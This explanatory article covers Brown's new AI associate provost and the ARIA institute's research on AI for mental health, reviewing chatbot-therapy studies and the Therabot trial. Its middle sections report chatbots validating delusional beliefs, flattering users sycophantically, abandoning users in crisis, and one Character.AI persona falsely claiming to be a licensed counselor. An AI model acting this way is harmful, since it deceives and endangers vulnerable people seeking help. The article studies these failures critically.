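Brown advertised the new post as a three-year appointment, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown names Michael Littman inaugural Associate Provost for AI*. Littman applied in October 2024 and began planning work in January 2025, six months before he left NSF. He reports to the provost and spends half his time in the computer science department. His job is to coordinate AI research, expand teaching about AI, advise administrative offices on using it, and build partnerships outside the university. In The Brown Daily Herald's *Singer, unicycler and computer scientist*, he said he knew of no other university with a job like it. He also said that AI should not be an imposition on anyone.

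Teaching has produced the most visible results. In March 2025 Doyle set up a committee on generative AI in teaching and learning, co-chaired by Littman and Eric Kaldor of Brown's teaching center. Its members read the book *Teaching with AI*, which suggests that professors might treat a B-minus as the new F if a chatbot can produce B-minus work on almost any assignment. Littman found this interesting but did not say Brown should adopt it. He hoped for a formal document by the end of 2025. The committee delivered a draft in February 2026, and Brown published the *Generative AI in Teaching and Learning (GAITL) Committee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) that July. The committee surveyed students but had none among its 13 members.

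The Brown Daily Herald's *University report finds split AI adoption patterns, concerns of risks* (2026) reported that 56% of undergraduate respondents and 67% of graduate and medical student respondents used generative AI daily or weekly. Over 70% of students in the life and physical sciences were frequent users, compared with 41% in the humanities and arts. Only a quarter of faculty respondents asked students to use it for coursework. The committee also checked about 3,000 syllabi from the two academic years before Littman took up his post and found that more than half had no AI policy.

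Students noticed the lack of consistent rules. Nick Burleson, a computer engineering student, told the Herald that "nobody has a clue of what to do". Many students who used AI worried that it was harming their thinking in the long term, and many faculty shared the concern, according to Brown University's *Q&A* (2026). Computer scientist Andy van Dam had warned about overreliance on AI when Brown created the post, though he was delighted that Littman would fill it.

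These complaints were about AI and the rules for using it, not about Littman, who largely agrees with them. He has said that mindless use of the tools "produces mindlessness" and that students who let AI do all the work harm themselves. By August 2026 he was worried about his own subject, saying in Brown University's *Transcending the boundaries of AI and science at Brown* that AI tools were undermining students' ability to engage deeply with programming, and asking how computer scientists could still teach it.

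In practice, the university has responded cautiously. In August 2026 an expanded committee gave professors sample statements on AI that they could adapt for their courses. Doyle planned to hold campus discussions that fall about whether Brown should have a minimum policy for every course. The committee also recommended updating the academic codes and eventually agreeing on standards with similar universities.

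Public accounts show fewer results in research and administration, and mostly describe plans. Littman wants to help researchers in other fields use AI, and he praised CNTR in August 2025 as work Brown would continue to build on. For administration, he proposed automating paperwork and making the university's computer systems less painful to use. In Ocean State Media's *A chat with Brown University’s new AI administrator*, he said that a campus is like a small town, with its own police, restaurants and health services, so Brown could try out AI and tell others what had failed.

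Littman is still involved in robotics. Brown CS's *Michael L. Littman* lists him as the teacher of Designing Humanity Centered Robots, a spring 2027 course.

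## The ARIA institute and AI for mental health, 2025 to 2026

The ARIA institute began work in the fall of 2025, a few months after Littman left NSF. Its researchers want to build AI assistants that understand the people they talk to and deserve their trust, and they chose mental health as the main test. ARIA has plans in all its research areas but appears to have published little so far. The more substantial evidence on AI and therapy comes from other researchers, including a group of CNTR affiliates at Brown and a Dartmouth laboratory that had already tested a therapy chatbot in a clinical trial.

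### The award and the people

NSF's $20 million grant runs from October 1, 2025 to September 30, 2030, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, a Dartmouth research center that takes part in ARIA. NSF announced five such institutes together, at a total cost of $100 million. The bank Capital One is contributing $1 million to ARIA over the five years.

ARIA's director, Ellie Pavlick, is a computer scientist who studies whether language models understand the words they use. She is also a research scientist at Google DeepMind, according to Brown Alumni Magazine, and Google is one of ARIA's collaborators, so the institute has ties to a company whose products it may need to judge. Venkatasubramanian is co-director, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute is scientific co-director, and Lisa Marsch of Dartmouth leads the work on behavioral and mental health. Other partners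 include Carnegie Mellon, New York University, two campuses of the University of California, and Data & Society, a research institute in New York. ARIA also includes legal scholars, who were absent from HCRI's staff page. One of them, the law professor Sonia Gipson Rankin, co-leads the University of New Mexico's part (UNM, 2025).

Neither of HCRI's leaders, Littman and Malle, appears to belong to ARIA. The announcements from Brown and its partners do not mention either as a member. Polhemus (2026), in *The Campus Can Be A Lab*, introduced Pavlick as a co-founder of ARIA and Littman only as associate provost. However, the announcements name only part of the team, so someone from HCRI could have a smaller role.

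### Why mental health

Pavlick said in Fast Company Middle East's *Does AI have a role to play in mental health treatment?* that the ARIA group first looked for the hardest things people were trying to do with AI. The researchers considered mental health but took it off the list because the consequences of a mistake were so frightening. They put it back when they realized that people were already using chatbots as therapists and that start-ups were selling therapy apps. Pavlick admitted that researchers have trouble telling the good products from the bad ones.

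ARIA plans to study existing chatbots and build new ones. The fact that people already use chatbots for mental health support is a better reason to study them than to build more. The case for building is that cost, distance or stigma keeps many people from getting any treatment. Pavlick said in Masters of Scale's *Can AI be the new frontier for mental health support?* that she was "fundamentally skeptical" at first, but that physicians and others who work closely on mental health made her more optimistic. The people most afraid of the idea were basic scientists who had never thought about mental health. Michael Frank, a Brown psychologist on the team, said in The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown awarded $20 million to lead artificial intelligence research institute* that the aim was to assist human therapists, not replace them.

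ARIA's proposal followed the three goals in NSF's call: grounding, instructability and alignment. The team then had to turn these goals into projects. At the launch meeting in November 2025, Pavlick said there were probably 40 possible themes and that she wanted about five, according to Brown University (2025). ARIA now lists four themes: AI that uses "world models" to reason about social situations; simulated people for testing AI systems before release; how norms and trust develop between a person and an AI; and collaboration with patients, clinicians and policymakers.

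### What practitioners saw when chatbots acted as therapists

The most detailed Brown study of AI therapy, *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* by Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, came out in October 2025, as ARIA was starting. It looked at large language models (LLMs) prompted to act as therapists using cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), in which a therapist helps a client examine and change unhelpful thoughts. The study was not an ARIA project. Brown University's *New study* (2025) described members of the team as affiliated with CNTR and said that Pavlick was not part of it.

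Seven CBT-trained peer counselors from an online support service wrote the prompts and tried them on themselves in 110 sessions. They met weekly to discuss the sessions. Zainab Iftikhar, a doctoral student, observed for 18 months according to the paper, though the dates it gives, May 18, 2023 to October 12, 2024, span just under 17. The researchers analyzed 60 of the group discussions, not the private sessions.

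They then asked three licensed psychologists to judge 27 simulated sessions. The researchers made these from public transcripts of conversations between real clients and human peer counselors, stopping at a client's message and having a model write the reply. This avoided exposing real clients to a possibly harmful chatbot. The researchers sorted the comments from both groups into 41 categories, then reduced these to 15 risks in five themes.

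| Theme | Risks |
|---|---|
| Lack of contextual adaptation | Rigid use of one method; dismissing the client's experience |
| Poor therapeutic collaboration | Talking too much; imposing solutions; validating unhealthy beliefs; "gaslighting", such as wrongly blaming clients for their own distress |
| Deceptive empathy | Phrases such as "I understand"; posing as a companion |
| Unfair discrimination | Gender bias; cultural bias; religious bias |
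| Lack of safety and crisis management | Greater danger for users who cannot spot mistakes; poor handling of crises; failing to recognize its own limits; abandoning the client |

In one simulated session, a client writes that she is a burden and that her father behaves as if he wished she had never been born. The model replies that she has shared a significant pain, "the feeling that your father might wish you'd not been born", and that this is a heavy burden to bear. All three psychologists thought the reply made matters worse. They judged that the client was losing touch with reality and that the model had reinforced her belief when it should have challenged it.

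The reply does not quite endorse the belief, since it presents the belief as a feeling, and counselors often repeat a client's words to show they have listened. But it includes no question about what the father did or whether his behavior could mean something else. A CBT therapist would normally get to those questions, and the model might have done so in its next message. The simulation could not show this because the client's next message in the transcript was a response to a human counselor.

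In another example, with the opposite problem, a client writes at 3:30 a.m. about feeling lonely and depressed. The model responds that it cannot provide the help needed and suggests a mental health professional or a trusted person, but gives no crisis line or other specific resource. One psychologist called this further rejection of someone who had already described being rejected. Training a model to be warmer may fix this failure but worsen the one in the example with the father.

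### How far the study goes

The study catalogs failures but does not measure how often they occur, so it doesn't show whether a model validates unhealthy beliefs in one session out of three or one out of 300, or which model does so most. Some of the categories also rest on very little evidence. The evidence for gender bias is one counselor's report that the system often flagged messages about women as perpetrators but let similar messages about men through. Iftikhar and colleagues acknowledge that the company's moderation filter, rather than the model, might be the cause.

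The label "deceptive empathy" depends more on a philosophical position than on an observation. Iftikhar and colleagues argue that a model has no self, so it deceives people whenever it writes "I understand". On that view, a better model would still deceive people, however much it helped them. Pavlick is less certain. In the Masters of Scale interview, she said that researchers lack good definitions of words like "understand" and "empathize", and should find out what people actually need from each other. She noted that some successful CBT programs basically just remind people to think things through in a certain way.

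Iftikhar and colleagues mention several limits. They prompted the models but did not train them further for therapy, the data came from one service, all the psychologists worked in one country, and no patients took part. The models were also old by late 2026: GPT-3 to GPT-4, two versions of Claude 3, and Llama 3.1 and 3.2. The study is good evidence that a CBT prompt did not make those models safe therapists, but it cannot show how often the same failures happen now.

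Human therapists make some of these mistakes too, as Iftikhar told Brown University, but a licensing board can discipline them and a patient can sue. No comparable system covers chatbots. On Character.AI, a site where users talk to AI characters, one called "Therapist" claimed to be a licensed counselor, while the site told users in a small disclaimer to treat everything the character said as fiction. The character had been used in more than 40 million conversations.

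### The Therabot trial

The main evidence that AI therapy can help comes from a trial of Therabot, a chatbot from Nicholas Jacobson's laboratory at Dartmouth. Dartmouth calls Therabot the first fully generative AI therapy chatbot to undergo a clinical trial. Jacobson is a co-investigator at ARIA and plans to build on Therabot there, but the trial came before the institute.

Heinz, Mackin and colleagues published the results in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025). They recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or generalized anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list. Among participants with depression, symptom scores fell by an average of 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 in the waiting-list group after four weeks, and by 7.93 and 4.22 after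 eight. Anxiety and eating disorder symptoms also improved more with Therabot. Participants used it for more than six hours on average and rated their relationship with it about as highly as patients rate theirs with a human therapist.

These effects are large, but people on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, so some of the difference may come from attention and expectation. The trial does not show that Therabot is as good as a therapist, or better than a simpler app. Therabot also differed from the chatbots in the Brown study, and from a general chatbot told to "act as a CBT therapist." Its developers had trained it on therapy dialogues that experts wrote for the purpose, and staff monitored its conversations and intervened when necessary.

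The two studies do not contradict each other. A chatbot can help most of its users and still fail a few of them badly, and a trial of this size would not reliably detect the few. Suppose that none of 106 users suffered a particular harm. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for the highest rate that would still be plausible:

$$\frac{3}{n} = \frac{3}{106} \approx 2.8\%$$

A serious harm to one user in 50 could therefore go undetected in the trial, but it would affect many people if millions used the product.

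### Simulated people and newer models

Pavlick told Brown University that most AI research relies on automatic scores with no human involved, whereas the counselor study had needed a team of clinical experts and more than a year of work. Companies release new models much faster than that. ARIA proposes that researchers test a system with what it calls "crash test dummies", realistic simulations of human behavior, before anyone vulnerable uses it. ARIA is still planning this work and has not published a simulator, but other groups built such tools in 2026.

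The usual method is to have one language model play the person seeking help while another plays the assistant. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) ran such pairs through 60 sessions each, with Google's Gemma 4 as the assistant. In some runs, a script interrupted the ordinary conversation with a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts. The simulated user could later insist that everything was fine, and the researchers checked whether the assistant accepted this without evidence. The Brown study could not have tested this because its design used one reply at a time.

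A simulation is useful only if it behaves like a person. *PAIR-SAFE* (2026) checked its simulated help-seeker against real counseling conversations, comparing each simulated reply, in meaning and style, with what the real client said next and with replies from mismatched people. If the simulator works, the correct pairs should be more alike. This is a sensible check on wording, but it doesn't show whether the simulator responds to harm as a patient would. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026), simulated users responded only slightly to a sycophantic assistant, one that flatters and agrees too readily. The researchers warned against taking this as evidence that such an assistant is safe for people.

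The same experiment offers some hope about how assistants respond to crises. The researchers had told the sycophantic assistant not to direct users to human or professional support. When simulated users expressed suicidal thoughts, the assistants still usually pointed them to a crisis line or to people they knew, and in the conversations the researchers read, no assistant discouraged users from seeking such help. These responses were better than the reply at 3:30 a.m., though most of these cases came from a single scenario.

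Excessive agreement is still a problem. *SimAI* (2026), a University of Washington-funded project that builds simulated patients from published case reports, got models to validate delusional beliefs in its safety tests. In *How do we understand when AI chatbots fail*, the newsletter writer epachesky reviewed three other sets of tests and found some improvements, but not very reassuring results overall. These projects used different models and methods, so they do not establish a trend, but they suggest that the most serious complaint in the Brown study still applies to later models than the ones it tested.

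Morrin et al. (2026) doubt that transcripts from real or simulated clients can settle the matter, because people in very different states of mind can say similar things. They want researchers to measure what happens to people afterward, such as whether they become more certain of a belief or sleep worse, and to link patients' donated conversations to their health records. ARIA could reasonably use simulations to find obvious failures quickly, but it would still need studies of this kind.

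### Norms, trust and who did the work

ARIA's research on norms and trust has produced a first paper, although it is not about mental health. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), including Pavlick, surveyed people about one recent task they had done with AI that felt like their own work and one that did not. In August 2026, 117 people began the survey and 52 finished it. ARIA's grant and Google funded the study.

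People felt that work was theirs when they had led it, but not when they had only approved what the AI produced. One respondent, who had reviewed everything, was "in the loop" but "wasn't in charge". People could feel ownership of work they couldn't have done alone. Only 42% said they could definitely have done the task that felt like theirs without AI, compared with 63% for the task that didn't. Two respondents who had long wanted to make illustrated books but could not draw were proud of the books AI had illustrated. The tasks that didn't feel like theirs were more often routine emails and formatting, which people could do but did not want to.

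HCRI had studied the rules people would expect a robot to follow, whereas this survey concerns norms for people who use AI. Whether respondents told others they had used AI depended heavily on what colleagues or clients would think, not only on how proud they were of the work. Some hid it because they feared getting no credit, and one lecturer would not tell AI-enthusiast colleagues about a failed experiment.

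Wei and colleagues call the survey exploratory, and its results are hard to generalize. They recruited through their own professional networks and social media, and most respondents were highly educated, heavy users of AI. Each person answered only once, so the survey also cannot show how trust in an AI system grows or breaks down over time, which ARIA says it wants to know.

### Patients, clinicians and sensors

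ARIA's collaboration with patients is less advanced. In CNTR's *Participatory design, human-AI systems, and imaginaries*, from late 2025, Venkatasubramanian wrote that some of the institute's early work would be to ask patients, families, therapists and others what they do and don't want from automated help. He complained that researchers constantly say they should involve the community but spend much less time saying how.

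Venkatasubramanian looked for ideas in a talk by the sociologist Janet Vertesi on how NASA's teams work with robots in space. In those teams, many people with different jobs organize themselves around one machine, whereas designers of AI assistants usually imagine one user and one chatbot. For mental health, this could mean a system that a patient, a family member and a therapist all use. He wondered how much of the lesson would transfer, since a Mars rover, unlike a chatbot, is rare, expensive and far away.

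Dartmouth has the most specific plans. In the first year, its researchers would look for quick changes in the body, behavior and thinking that come before serious symptoms in people with major depression. In the second, they would study substance use, particularly opioids, and combine sensor and brain imaging data to intervene before a relapse. The first year of the grant ended in September 2026, but no results seem to be public yet.

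This work would collect very personal data. Two of the Dartmouth researchers had developed MoodCapture, an app that uses a phone's front camera and facial recognition to detect the onset of depression. A warning before a relapse could save someone's life, but the same information would be valuable to an insurer or employer. Pavlick has listed privacy among the open questions, along with accuracy and when to involve a therapist. Patients may well decide they do not want some of these systems, and ARIA's promise to listen to them will mean little unless their objections can stop a project.

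### Whether language models understand the world

When Brown University announced ARIA in July 2025, it said new systems were needed because language models, unlike humans, have no mental model of the world. It added that they do not understand cause and effect and have little intuition about what people are thinking or feeling. This was the university's wording, not a quotation from Pavlick.

A world model is an internal representation of how things are arranged and what causes what, which a person or machine can use to predict what will happen. Pavlick's own research had already cast doubt on the university's flat denial. She and a colleague gave GPT-3, a model trained only on text, a few examples of what "left" means in a simple grid, and it worked out what "right" means. A system with no model of anything should not be able to do this, though this small piece of spatial knowledge is far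 from an understanding of a person in distress.

Later work also conflicts with the statement. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) presents evidence that language models combine theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, with the ability to infer what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Therapy would also require a model to use these abilities at the right moment. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) addresses that problem in models that handle both images and text by measuring how far theory of mind carries over into coordinated action with others.

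Brown's July 2025 statement was too strong at the time and looks worse now. Steven Frankland, a cognitive scientist at Dartmouth and ARIA, made the case for the research more carefully, saying it was unclear whether current models learn and reason in the ways most useful to people. The case for ARIA's work holds even if language models understand some things, because it requires only that their understanding be unreliable, and the safety tests support that.

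### Systems that should not exist

Speaking of mental health AI systems, Pavlick told Brown University that "not all of them will have a net benefit" and that ARIA would ask which ones should be built. She particularly doubts that people will end up wanting one chatbot for everything. The same system now helps with chemistry, homework, spreadsheets and emotional distress, though nobody designed it for the last of these. She has suggested alternatives, such as a watch that gives small nudges or a journal that helps people reflect.

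She also rejects the idea that people can only adapt to whatever technology companies produce. She told Polhemus that she had seen "Prompt Engineer" on a list of jobs that would supposedly survive AI, and thought this showed a complete lack of imagination.

ARIA has not yet published a test for deciding whether a system should exist. At the launch, its researchers discussed rating the trustworthiness of AI systems, much as the magazine Consumer Reports rates products. Ratings would help a careful buyer, but someone in a crisis at night is unlikely to consult them, and a company could keep selling a product that scored badly. Iftikhar and colleagues proposed stronger safeguards, including mandatory certification, regular audits and supervision by a trained professional. They cited an Illinois measure, HB 1806, that forbids AI from making independent therapeutic decisions. Only governments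 can impose rules like these, so legislators will partly decide Pavlick's question about which systems should exist.
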